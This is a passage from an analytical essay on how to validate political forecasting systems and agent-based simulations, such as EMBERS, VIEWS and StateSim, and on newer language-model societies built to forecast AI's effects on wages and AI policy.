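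This reverses the usual pattern, in which models do well on continuing events and badly on change. Much of the reason is that organisers announce protests in advance. About 68% of the warnings during the Brazilian unrest came from a component that searched news and social media for calls to protest on a stated date. The team listed those protests as a success in 2014, but Muthiah and colleagues concede that EMBERS missed their start and caught only the later growth. They class such protests as spontaneous, with known grievances but unpredictable timing, and consider planned protests much easier to forecast.

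Two later failures had more ordinary causes. Early in 2015 the team replaced the software that recognised dates in text. The new version didn't support Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules, but these weren't enough. EMBERS became worse at finding announced protests, and in March it failed to predict the sudden growth of protests against Brazil's president, in which about a million people took part. In Mexico, protesters used the tag "#1Dmx" for protests planned for 1 December 2014, the anniversary of the president's inauguration. EMBERS couldn't read dates in that form and failed to predict how large that day's protests would be.

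In Brazil and Mexico, forecasting skill fell because of a change in the software or in how people wrote dates, not because politics had changed in ways the theory could not explain. A test on old data would probably not have revealed the date problem.

### Live forecasts of war deaths

The closest current equivalent for wars is VIEWS, developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict each month, up to three years ahead. Its team scored several simple baselines on every country for 2018 to 2023 in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025). The scores show how much conditions can affect a forecasting rule that never changes.

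One baseline always forecasts zero deaths. Another repeats the death count from the latest known month, with some random spread. A third treats the death counts of 12 past months as equally likely outcomes. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) gives those months for 2018 as November 2016 to October 2017. The score measures how far the forecast distribution was from the actual number of deaths, and lower is better. The zero forecast's score is the average number of deaths per country per month.

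| Year | Always zero | Latest month | Past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |

In 2019 the 12-month rule had an error 60% smaller than the forecast of zero. In 2021 its error was only 12% smaller, and in 2022 it was slightly larger. The rule was the same throughout, but large wars had begun in Ethiopia and Ukraine.

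The unusually high 679 for 2023 probably has the opposite cause. The forecasts for that year used data up to October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was killing huge numbers of people. A truce came in November, but the rule kept forecasting October's death toll for every month of 2023. Someone who chose this baseline for its record up to 2020 would have had no warning of this.

More sophisticated models have had trouble beating such rules. According to Hegre and colleagues, a forecast of no change beat most entries on common measures in the VIEWS team's previous competition. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that a combination of the entries did significantly better than the average entry. That supports combining models, but beating the average entry was an easy test if most entries did worse than a forecast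 of no change.

Newer results are better for the models. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), the 2020 version of VIEWS and a newer neural network, HydraNet, clearly beat the "no change" baseline on most measures, though the baseline stayed competitive on the Brier score. HydraNet did better than VIEWS on the main measure using only the pattern of past violence, while VIEWS also included political and economic variables. This is discouraging for anyone planning a simulated society, because such a model adds grievances, leaders and institutions to that pattern.

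Researchers now often use the forecasts that VIEWS published at the time as the benchmark for new models. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) does this for four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. The comparison favours the new model, because its developers could see the outcomes before they published, while VIEWS made its forecasts before the events and had optimised them for horizons of up to 36 months.

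A few wars can also determine which model scores best. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) uses August 2024 to July 2025 as its test year, in which 77 countries had at least one death from conflict. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine, which came next. A model that forecast Ukraine well could have the lowest total error even if it forecast almost every other country poorly.

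In *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (ReliefWeb, 2025), PRIO reports that the live forecasts from its VIEWS model correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. PRIO gives no score for the obvious baseline of repeating the previous year's list, which might do about as well because long wars dominate such lists.

The 2026 forecasts will soon provide another test. VIEWS projected 28,300 deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. By the time of the announcement, 59,600 people had already died in Ukraine in 2025 and 7,200 in Sudan. PRIO says the forecasts tend to be conservative. The projection for Sudan had more than doubled within a month, so aid agencies using a forecast from four weeks earlier would have seen a figure less than half as high.

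The current VIEWS challenge tests 13 teams' probability forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, made with data only up to April 2024. Because one year provides little evidence, its organisers give about equal weight to that year and to backcasts for 2018 to 2023.

### When AI changes the relations

A forecaster of AI's social effects should expect the kind of change that weakened the task force's model. Suppose a model of how job losses lead to protest is fitted to several decades of factory closures. Those closures hit whole towns at once, and many of the workers belonged to unions. If AI replaces designers and junior programmers scattered across many cities, the same rise in unemployment may cause less protest, or lead people to express their anger in elections instead. The model would still score well on withheld factory closures, so that test would not reveal the problem.

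AI can also degrade the data that forecasts rely on, even if politics stays the same. EMBERS depended on public calls to protest, and its recall fell by a third when the team removed social media. A similar system would lose precision if automated accounts posted thousands of false calls, and it would lose its lead time if organisers planned through private AI assistants.

Advocates of simulated societies argue that agent-based models may hold up better than regressions when conditions change. A regression learns relations between totals, such as unemployment and protests, whereas an agent-based model has rules for individuals, which may still hold when those relations change. For example, a leader who wants to keep power will probably still want it after AI has transformed the economy. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only to the parts of a model that describe lasting behaviour.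 StateSim's team tuned its indicator weights to past data, so those weights can go out of date. Lustick's six quarterly reports from 2012 and 2013 are too short a record to show whether forecasting skill lasts when conditions change.

A more informative test would fit a model to the years before a known upheaval, such as the end of the Cold War, and compare its forecasts for the years after with a baseline's. A language model's training text may already describe what happened, which would make the test less reliable. A model that failed would be a poor choice for forecasting AI's effects. Passing would justify more trust, though AI may disrupt relationships that held through the end of the Cold War. Users would still need to score the model's live forecasts each year, and they would see a decline in the scores only after some bad forecasts had been issued.

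## Judging a simulation by something other than its predictions

StateSim's designers always judged it by more than its forecasting scores. Bharathy and Silverman write that a social model should generally be used for exploration and learning, and they advise against using one for prediction. They scored StateSim's predictions anyway, because "without predictions, one cannot really evaluate a model quantitatively". They and their colleagues also reported that soldiers found the simulated people realistic, that a simulated leader behaved much like the real one, and that some wrong forecasts made sense in hindsight. This evidence is easier to collect than years of live forecasts, so anyone who commissions a simulation will probably be shown some of it.

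### Seven Army schools

In the early 2010s the StateSim team built a training game for the US Army called Metis: Attack the Net. Battalion staff planned operations for 10,000 troops against about 150 insurgents, who lived among 100,000 simulated Afghans in three towns and two rural areas. The simulation controlled the troops, the insurgents and the civilians, but the trainees saw only a military map display and never realised they were using StateSim. The Army installed the game at seven schools after a three-day acceptance test at each.

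Silverman and colleagues liken these tests to a Turing test because the users decided whether the simulated people were as realistic as real ones. But in Alan Turing's test, a judge questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Army's testers saw only the game and knew that it was a game. They could say whether anything looked wrong, but they had no real events to compare it with.

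Their approval is still some evidence that the game works for training, which mainly needs opponents who react plausibly. An instructor who had served in Afghanistan would notice if villagers ignored an air strike. Silverman and colleagues go further and treat the acceptance tests as evidence that combining theories from many disciplines produces valid models. They say they don't know how else the models could have passed.

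Silverman and colleagues survey military simulations, most of which use agents that follow simple scripts. They grant that such agents can be very effective at immersing players as long as events stick to the script. Users can therefore find agents convincing even when no psychological theory is behind them. To learn whether StateSim's theories made a difference, the Army would have had to give the same instructors a scripted version of the game as well, without telling them which was which.

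Bharathy and Silverman proposed a stricter test in 2012. Experts would read sequences of events, some from the model and some from the historical record, and try to tell them apart. Suppose an expert reads 20 sequences, half of them real. Someone who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for concluding that the expert can spot the simulation. But an expert who judges each sequence correctly 70% of the time would reach 15 only 42% of the time, so a poor model would usually pass. With 100 independent judgements from several such experts, an equally strict threshold would detect the simulation about 98% of the time.

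The organisers would also have to remove names and dates. Otherwise an expert on Thailand would recognise the real history, and the test would measure the expert's knowledge of it.

A simulation might produce output that experts can't tell from real records and still be unable to forecast. For example, an invented weather record for London in July could fool a meteorologist, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the weather on a particular day or work out how the weather would respond to a new change in the climate.

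Lustick (2016), in *Computer Assisted Agent-Based Modeling for Intelligence Purposes*, lists two benefits of a country model, recognition and surprise. An example of surprise came from his model of Syria and Iraq. The modellers gave some alienated agents in Iraq the identity of the Iraqi state, and some in Kurdistan the Kurdish one. This had little effect in Iraq, but in Kurdistan the authorities' territory grew a great deal. The result could be an insight about Kurdistan or an accident of how the modellers arranged the agents. Users who trusted the model because its other output looked familiar can't tell which, so face validity helps least with surprising results, which are the most valuable.

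### One prime minister, three kinds of decision

The comparison of the real and simulated Thai prime ministers looks more objective because it produces a number. Bharathy and Silverman sorted the two leaders' decisions into hostile, neutral and friendly, and found similar shares of each. They measured the match with a statistic they call mutual entropy, which came out below 0.05. On their scale, 1 means no correlation, so they took a low value as a sign of agreement. In 2020 Silverman and colleagues gave the figure as 0.045 and concluded that the two leaders' actions were "identical".

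The formula they print is the standard one for mutual information:

M = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If X is the real leader's decision in a given month and Y is the simulated leader's, M measures how much knowing the simulated decision reduces uncertainty about the real one. A value of zero means it doesn't reduce that uncertainty at all, which is the opposite of how the team interpreted it.

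Suppose a real leader is hostile in 12 of 16 months and friendly in the other four. Two simulated leaders have exactly the same shares:

| | Hostile months | Friendly months | Friendly months that match the real leader's | M (in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated leader A | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Simulated leader B | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Leader A copies every real decision and gets the highest possible score. Leader B is friendly in the wrong months, so B's decisions don't help anyone guess the real ones.

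By the standard definition, 0.045 is a bad result, because two unrelated series of about 50 decisions, sorted into three categories, would score about 0.04 or 0.05 on average by chance, depending on the base of the logarithm.

A kinder possibility is that the team measured how much a decision's type reveals about whether it was real or simulated, since the 52 real decisions and the 56 simulated ones don't pair up. M would then be 0 if the real and simulated leaders made each type of decision in the same proportions, and 1 if they had no types in common. This fits the team's description of the scale. But the published shares would then give an M of about 0.002, so the 0.045 must come from other data or another calculation.

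On this reading, a low M means only that the two leaders made similar proportions of each kind of decision. The pass mark in 2012 was an M far below 0.1, but in 2020 Silverman and colleagues described it as below 1. Almost any leader would pass the later rule. A simulated prime minister who reversed the real proportions, with 71% of decisions friendly and 24% hostile, would score about 0.18.

Three categories can't distinguish much. A curfew, a mass arrest and a massacre all count as hostile, and a speech about peace and an amnesty both count as friendly. The samples are also small, with about 50 decisions on each side, so a standard test could not reliably tell the real leader from a simulated one whose hostile share was anywhere between about 55% and 85%.

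Bharathy and Silverman did try other numbers of categories. They ran the simulation 30 times and compared each run with the others using chi-square, a statistic that grows as two sets of counts diverge. They then compared the real record with the runs. If the simulated leader is a good copy, the real record should look like one more run. They print the results for the real record and a few of the runs, two of which appear here:

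| Categories | Real record against the runs | Run 1 against the others | Run 2 against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 27.4 |
| 9 | 123.7 | 4.2 | 22.9 |

With two or three categories, the real prime minister looks like another simulation run, but with nine he is more than five times as far from the simulations as the more unusual of these two runs.

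The 123.7 doesn't prove that the model is bad, because a single rare action can inflate the statistic. If the simulated leader takes some action 0.1 times per run on average and the real one took it three times, that action adds (3 − 0.1)² / 0.1 = 84. Bharathy and Silverman chose three categories partly to avoid this problem, citing a rule of thumb that every category, or at least 80% of them, should contain five or more decisions. But the neutral category held only 4% of each leader's decisions, or about two, so the three-category comparison fails both versions of the rule and only the two-category comparison meets it.

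A more informative test would check whether the real and simulated leaders responded in the same way after each attack in the south. The model would have to be right more often than a program that always chose a hostile response, which would be right 71% of the time.

### Rereading the false alarms

Bharathy and Silverman argue that rules set in advance forced them to count some of StateSim's coup warnings for Bangladesh and Thailand as errors. They argue that the model should get credit for what they call narrative validity, because it produced a believable account of how a takeover comes about, and the takeover in Bangladesh came only eleven days late.

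An evaluator should distinguish a forecast that was off by eleven days from one that was off by eleven years. But the rereading of the Thailand forecast was loose. Bharathy and Silverman write that the rising likelihood there pointed to an event in 2007, although the army seized power in September 2006, in the eleventh of the twelve test quarters. An interpretation that fits either date doesn't test the model's timing.

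It helps to ask which outcomes would have counted against the model once the simulated likelihood had risen:

| What happens next | Available explanation |
|---|---|
| A coup within the test period | The forecast was right |
| A coup a year or two later | The timing was off, but the mechanism was right |
| No coup, but scandals and protests | The potential for a coup was there |
| No coup, and calm | History took one of its less likely paths |

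Bharathy and Silverman write that a gap between the model and the real world does not automatically make the model invalid. This is true of any single forecast, but if it excuses every case where the model gave a high likelihood and no coup followed, only a coup in a country with a low likelihood could count against the model. The team had also modelled Sri Lanka and Vietnam, which had no coups in those years, so a high likelihood there would have been evidence against the mechanism. Bharathy and Silverman print charts only for Bangladesh and Thailand.

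To make a narrative testable, the modellers would have to write it down before the test, including how soon the coup should follow, which steps should come before it, and which results they would accept as failure.

Even a narrative that passes might be wrong, because other mechanisms may lead to the same outcome. Suppose the rival explanation is that armies with a history of coups seize power when a government interferes with officers' promotions. An analyst who considers the two explanations equally likely then sees a coup. If a coup had a 60% chance under both, the odds are still even. If it had a 60% chance under StateSim's mechanism but only 30% under the rival, the analyst should now be 67% confident in StateSim's mechanism. The coup supports that mechanism only to the extent that it was less likely under the rival. Better evidence would come from a corrupt, unpopular government whose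 officers are content, or from a clean, popular one that meddles with promotions, because the two explanations lead to different predictions in both cases.

Bharathy and Silverman say that adding theories to a model often increases its explanatory power and the richness of its narratives. But a story with more steps is less likely to be entirely right. If a coup story has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole story has a 33% chance. The steps also all come from the same program, so they will fit together whether or not they are true.

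Simulations help people visualise their own theories, which can make those theories seem more credible than they are. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist at Sandia National Laboratories, gives this warning in *Why Models Don't Forecast*, a draft essay for the US National Academies, and connects it with confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. As a remedy, Bharathy and Silverman sensibly suggest asking outside experts to try to reject the model's stories.

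Some agent-based modellers reply that explanation is a separate goal from prediction, a distinction central to *Inverse Generative Social Science*. They are right, but an explanation still has to do better than its rivals on some test, and fitting an already known outcome is too easy a test.

### The simulation manifesto

The strongest argument for these models treats them as disciplined thought experiments. Lustick and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' forecasts against what happened, make it in *The simulation manifesto* (2021). They begin with two ways of thinking about a threat. An analyst who takes the inside view studies one case closely, asking why a government acted as it did and what it might do next. An analyst who takes the outside view asks how often actors of that type behave that way. Lustick and Tetlock argue that neither view can anticipate rare and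 disastrous events such as sneak attacks and pandemics.

To plan for such events, governments need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome with and without a given policy. Lustick and Tetlock think simulations are the best way to combine the two views, because a program can rerun history from the same starting point with different chance events.

Simulations are attractive partly because they allow comparisons that historians can't make, since the real Middle East has only one history. In one of Lustick's earlier experiments, his team ran 100 pairs of simulated futures for his composite Middle Eastern country. One future in each pair included moderate violence between Israelis and Palestinians, and the other did not. The violence weakened loyalty to the regime in most pairs, but not all.

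The team also tried different responses to extreme instability in the region and recorded how often the regime's identity came out as the most common one:

| Response | Rate at which the regime's identity was dominant |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Repression by the regime | 24 |
| US diplomacy | 26 |
| Both | 65 |

Repression alone adds 9 points and diplomacy alone adds 11, but together they add 50. This result is useful as a thought experiment. An analyst can see from it that two weak measures might work only in combination, and can then examine the program to find out why.

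It is dangerous as advice because it would encourage Washington to welcome repression by friendly governments. The figure of 65 depends on how the designers turned "repression" into rules. If repression also drives real people into the opposition, and the rules omit or understate this effect, the recommended policy could bring down the regime it was meant to save.

### Bangladesh, 2013

The manifesto's main example is a study that supported US policymaking in the summer of 2013, according to a page at the University of Pennsylvania. The question was whether stability and democracy in Bangladesh would fare better if a neutral caretaker government ran the upcoming election or if the ruling Awami League did. Lustick's group used its V-SAFT software to simulate many possible futures for the country.

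The Awami League's government ran the election in January 2014, and the main opposition party boycotted it. Nobody will ever observe the election that a caretaker government would have run, so evaluators can score only half of the forecast. Suppose two models had given these invented probabilities of serious unrest, and serious unrest followed:

| | If a caretaker ran the election | If the Awami League ran it | Brier score for what happened |
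|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |

Models A and B score the same against the outcome, but a diplomat who trusted model A would have pressed for a caretaker government, and one who trusted model B would not have.

Lustick and Tetlock ask for conditional forecasts that are well calibrated, so that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and US agencies have asked Lustick's group for more of them. Lustick lists questions about the effects of Hugo Chávez's death, the king of Thailand's death, and arming tribes in Kunduz and Kandahar. In another study, Lustick and two colleagues simulated a drawdown of the international force in those two Afghan provinces. Chávez died in March 2013, most foreign troops left Afghanistan by the end of 2014, and the king died in October 2016. Anyone who still has the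 reports could score the forecasts for those events, if they were specific enough. The sample would be small, but the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known.

### Usefulness instead of accuracy

The journal that published the manifesto also published several commentaries on it. In one, *Reaction*, Kwakkel and Auping (2021) favour theory-guided simulation but see little new in the proposal. They point out that researchers have practised "exploratory modelling" for about thirty years, running a model under many different assumptions to see what could happen.

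They also object to reading probabilities off such runs. Suppose a simulated coup occurs whenever the army's loyalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.3. If the modellers draw loyalty evenly from the whole scale, 30% of runs end in a coup. If they think loyalty below 0.2 is unrealistic and draw evenly from 0.2 to 1, 12.5% do, under the same rules. The percentage changes only because the modellers' opinion about the army has changed. For the Bangladesh study, Kwakkel and Auping wanted to know how well its three scenarios represented the whole set of runs and which assumptions had produced each scenario.

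More controversially, they argue that people should judge such models by perceived usefulness rather than Brier scores. They think accuracy on past events proves little, because real politics is not a closed system and a model can reproduce history for the wrong reasons. Their example is a 2014 study of the American shale boom by Auping and colleagues. No run of its energy model produced high oil prices between 2010 and 2020, which contradicted the conventional wisdom at NATO. The researchers then used some of the price paths to identify which oil-exporting states would be most vulnerable to price swings.

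This example is better evidence for checking predictions than for ignoring them. "No run produced high prices" is a strong claim about the world, and it was only partly right. Brent crude averaged more than $100 a barrel in 2011, 2012 and 2013, then between about $40 and $75 in every year from 2015 to 2020. The study would have been very useful to a planner who prepared for cheap oil in the second half of the decade, because it was right about that period.

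People can be satisfied with a model that doesn't help them, so the satisfaction of Silverman's trainees and Lustick's experts is weak evidence that the models were useful. A fairer test would be whether people who use a model make better decisions than similar people who don't. Popper, Lempert and colleagues argue for a similar standard in *Forecasts and decisions* (2021). They find the manifesto persuasive, but where uncertainty is too deep for good forecasts, they want to judge the work by whether it leads to better decisions rather than better predictions.

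Their field, decision-making under deep uncertainty, looks for policies that do tolerably well in many possible futures. In this invented example, a foreign government chooses a policy before a disputed election, and the numbers are the damage expected in each future, from 0 to 10:

| | Army stays out | Army intervenes | Opposition turns to violence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press for a caretaker government | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
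| Back the ruling party | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Fund observers and prepare aid | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Funding observers has the mildest worst case, and the government can see this without knowing how likely each future is. This helps when nobody can estimate the chance of a coup.

But each number in the table is a conditional forecast. If aid does nothing to limit opposition violence, the 5 in the last column of futures might really be a 9, which would make pressing for a caretaker the safest choice. With this method, the government doesn't have to know how likely each future is, but it still has to know what each policy would do.

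McNamara adds that some good decisions don't depend on forecasts. Officials can keep part of a budget unallocated or hedge between policies, and too much attention to the forecast can distract them from doing so. McNamara also notes that weather forecasters improve because they get prompt feedback on their errors. A political forecast of what would happen under a policy gives no such feedback if nobody adopts the policy, so forecasters can't learn from their mistakes in the same way.

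### Does a what-if question need less validation?

Silverman and colleagues advise governments to leave early warning to statistics and use simulations to compare responses. A simulation used this way may still have to forecast well.

A model can compare policies correctly even when its forecasts are wrong, provided it makes the same error for every policy. If it overstates the chance of rebellion by 20 points under each one, it will still rank them correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy still measures weight loss correctly.

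This works only if the error is the same under every policy, and we rarely have reason to expect that of political models. An intervention changes one thing that usually moved together with others. If a model mistook one of these things for the cause, as could happen with the complaints and army attacks in the earlier two-indicator example, its error will be larger for the new policy than for the old one.

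A good forecasting record therefore isn't enough to justify using a model to compare policies. A bad record is still a warning sign, because every comparison includes a forecast of what will happen if policy stays the same. A model that gets that forecast wrong may still be right about the difference a new policy would make, but its users would have no reason to believe that it is.

StateSim designers Bharathy and Silverman write that a model for entertainment needs little validation, a training game needs somewhat more, and a test bed for designing policies needs "extensive" validation. McNamara similarly argues that checking should increase with the stakes, since researchers can keep correcting a model but decision makers may commit money and lives based on it. Lustick notes that the law also requires the US Defense Department to verify and validate any model or simulation it deploys.

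Lustick and Matthew Tubin have suggested treating part of this work as a check of construct validity, meaning whether a model's parts properly represent the concepts in its theory. If "repression" only reduces the number of protesters, for example, a reviewer can object before anyone runs the program. Such reviews are worthwhile, but a program can pass one even if its theory is wrong.

When experts disagree about the theory, modellers can build each rival theory as a separate model. Kwakkel and Auping describe a study of home-grown terrorism in which Erik Pruyt and Kwakkel simulated two competing explanations and looked for policies that worked under both. Such a policy is a safer choice because its success doesn't depend on which of the two explanations is right, though there may be a third that nobody modelled.

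*Agent‐based models with qualitative data are thought experiments, not policy engines*, another commentary on the manifesto, cites a study that could be used to test whether a model is more than a thought experiment. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied Indian village councils where the authorities had reserved the post of council head for women in randomly chosen villages. Because the choice was random, the difference between villages with and without the rule measures its effect. A modeller could simulate the councils under both conditions and record the predicted effect before seeing the results. An evaluator would then score the model on the difference between the two policies, which could never be observed in the Bangladesh election. Governments don't randomise coups or troop withdrawals, so success on village councils would be only indirect evidence about those. But if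 a model couldn't predict how a new council head would change a village's spending on wells and roads, there would be little reason to trust its advice on a civil war.

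## Language-model societies and the plans to forecast AI's effects with them

StateSim's designers relied on country experts to set the weights behind each simulated leader's decisions. A modeller using a language model can skip most of that work by describing a person and a situation in ordinary sentences, asking the model what the person would do, and repeating this for every member of the society. Researchers now propose using these simulated societies to forecast how AI will affect wages, laws and the AI industry itself.

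### One worker, one year

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Chinese workers over five years. The model is small enough to show how each part of a language-model society works.

Each worker starts as a persona, a description that tells the language model whom to play. The program draws an age group, an occupation, a wage and a level of exposure to AI from distributions based mostly on official statistics, then turns these traits into sentences. The description of a worker with medium exposure includes the news that some colleagues have lost their jobs, followed by "You're worried but not yet panicking." The researchers wrote that sentence, so the worker's mood is their assumption.

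Other teams build each persona from a real person's record. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Joon Sung Park and others interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put each transcript into a prompt.

The agent also needs a memory, a record that the program feeds into later prompts. The workers in Hu and colleagues' simulation have only a list of their own past choices. More elaborate agents store notes on what they have seen and heard, retrieve the relevant ones, and write summaries and plans for themselves.

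The agents share an environment, which for these workers is only the current year and the unemployment rate. Other simulated societies have streets, weather, a social network and messages. In *ABSClaw*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) complain that modellers usually invent these environments. Their software instead takes people from surveys and censuses, places from online maps, and social ties from real networks.

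Once a year, the language model answers for each employed worker with one word: Upgrade (learn AI skills), Migrate (change occupation), Resist (stay put) or Exit. Fixed rules then determine the outcome. A production worker on the average wage of 78,561 yuan who upgrades successfully gets 21% more, or about 95,000 yuan. A failed attempt costs 5% of the wage, and staying in a highly exposed job costs 25%, which leaves about 59,000 yuan.

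Some societies instead use a game master, a program that reads what an agent wants to do and determines the result. If an agent announces a strike, the game master determines how many colleagues join. When the game master is also a language model, language models generate both the agents' choices and their consequences.

At the end of each run, the program adds up the outcomes. Hu and colleagues divided the average wage of the best-paid tenth of workers by that of the worst-paid tenth. They repeated their main comparison 30 times.

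Most of this machinery is ordinary programming. He and colleagues reduce social simulations to 26 basic operations, such as sending a message, transferring money or recording a measurement, and only one of the 26 asks a language model for a decision. (In their system, a language model also writes the program that strings the operations together.)

That one operation replaces the hand-written decision rules of the older models. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) calls those rules a "knowledge bottleneck", because modellers had to anticipate and program every factor in a decision. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so its agents can respond to events that the modeller never thought of. For example, a language-model leader can react to a faked video of himself, whereas a StateSim leader could do so only if somebody had added faked videos to the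 program.

The drawback is that nobody specified this behaviour. An analyst could trace a StateSim leader's raid on a rebel camp to a particular weight and argue for a different one. A language-model leader will also give a reason for the raid, but that reason is more generated text, and the analyst has no equivalent weight to correct. Somebody can also adjust the wording of the prompt until the output looks right.

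### Six projects

Hu and colleagues' model is one of several that apply this method, or something close to it, to AI's effects. MIT's Project Iceberg is the largest, and *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) has language models play the companies and governments that real AI policies affect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for AI models and the benchmarks that rank them. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes and grades stories about AI's harms. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, a forum post by a team that includes Jonas Kgomo and Echo Huang, proposes a simulated town.

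| Project | Who is simulated | What it estimates | Period | Check against reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1,000 Chinese workers | The wage gap, with and without AI and training subsidies | 5 years | Starting population only |
| Chopra and colleagues | 151 million US workers | Share of wages paid for skills that AI can perform | The present | Career moves, and use of one AI model by state |
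| Le and colleagues | Companies, agencies, governments and other groups | Whether an AI policy passes, whom it affects, and whether it helps or harms them | Up to each policy's outcome | Legislative records, researched cases and expert analyses |
| Dave and colleagues | AI companies, a regulator, funders and consumers | The gap between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction | 40 months | None |
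| Barnett and colleagues | Nobody | How harmful AI would seem under different policies | About 5 years ahead | Ratings by members of the public |
| *Decision Engine* | 200 to 400 townspeople | Jobs, wages and inequality | Several years | Planned |

### Where the wage gap comes from

In Hu and colleagues' main run, the best-paid tenth of workers earned 5.3 times as much as the worst-paid tenth at the start and 7.7 times as much after five years. Three other language models produced larger ratios, between 8.8 and 9.8. The researchers take this as a sign that the finding doesn't depend on one model, but language models are trained on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake.

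A more revealing comparison switched off the AI shocks, the language model, or both. These are the average ratios after five years:

| | With AI shocks | Without AI shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Workers choose at random | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Over half of the widening happens without any AI shocks. When workers choose at random, the shocks make no difference. The forecast that AI widens the gap therefore depends on which workers the language model sends for training, and nobody has compared its choices with those of real Chinese workers.

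The simulation might well do badly in that comparison. Its workers tried to learn AI skills 3,289 times in five years, so about two-thirds of them tried every year. When the researchers added a subsidy of 3,000 yuan for low earners, between 93% and 97% of those eligible signed up each year. Companies train commercial language models to be helpful and sensible, and Anthis and colleagues warn that this can make simulated people unrealistically agreeable. Such models may be poor at simulating a worker who is too tired for evening classes.

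One of the fixed rules also has a large effect. It sets the chance that a worker in a highly exposed job changes occupation or leaves work at 54%, based on an estimate that AI could replace about 54% of Chinese jobs over the coming decades. If the rule applies every year, as the results suggest, only 0.46⁵, or 2%, of these workers would remain in those jobs after five years. That is about four of the original 180, and the simulation ended with one. Hu and colleagues credit the language model's flexibility for this shift, but the rule alone would have produced most of it.

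Hu and colleagues checked their model against reality by comparing its 1,000 starting workers with China's statistics on age, occupation and pay. The workers matched, with wages within 5%, but the researchers had used those statistics to create them, so the match is verification rather than validation. They describe their results as evidence about mechanisms "rather than validated forecasts" and note that the model contains no firms, vacancies or wage bargaining.

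### 151 million workers

Project Iceberg gives each simulated American worker an occupation, a county and a set of skills, and lists more than 13,000 AI tools. For every occupation, Chopra and colleagues add up the skills that these tools can perform, weighted by how important and how common each skill is. The tools can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, about $1.2 trillion. Technology occupations, where people already use AI heavily, account for 2.2 percentage points of that.

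Producing these figures doesn't require simulated workers to make any decisions. Chopra and colleagues state that the index doesn't predict job losses or the speed of adoption, and they leave simulations of adoption to future work. The number of agents is a good indication of how detailed the map is, but it isn't yet evidence of how accurate a forecast would be.

They validated the index in two ways. In one, they tested whether workers tend to move between occupations with similar skills, and reported a score of 85%. In the main text, this score is recall, the share of common career moves that are between occupations the method rates as similar. In a chart caption, it is closer to precision, the share of similar pairs that correspond to real moves. The two can differ widely, so readers need to know which one the 85% is.

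The other test sorted the states into three groups, once by the index and once by how much people there use Claude, Anthropic's language model. The two sortings put 69% of states in the same group. Random sorting would have done so for about 37%, given 13 states in each of the top and bottom groups. However, Chopra and colleagues ran this test on the 2.2% index for technology jobs. The 11.7% index ranks the states quite differently, with Delaware and South Dakota above California, so the test gives it little support.

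They also interpret the errors as a sign that the index identifies exposure before adoption, because it was higher than Claude usage suggested in 18% of states and lower in 13%. That is about nine states against six or seven, and chance would often produce such a split.

*Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) reports a related project that went further. Chopra and others simulated whether 8.4 million New Yorkers were working or looking for work, and compared the totals with census and labour statistics. This is the right kind of comparison if the model was built without those statistics, but it tests the model on the past job market, not on the changes AI will bring. The paper concludes that language-model simulations will most likely complement existing methods, mainly by suggesting and stress-testing hypotheses.

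### Simulated companies and real AI laws

Le and colleagues ran the most demanding test of the six. They collected 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and asked language models to use evidence dated before each decision to predict whether the policy would pass, which groups it would affect, and whether each group would gain or lose.

To test predictions of passage, they used 99 bills, of which 38 became law and 61 failed. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passed bills and the accuracy on failed bills. Always predicting failure scores 0.50, so the base rate can't inflate the score.

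| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checking only whether it is a US federal bill | 0.86 |
| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Language model with the text and earlier events | 0.89 |
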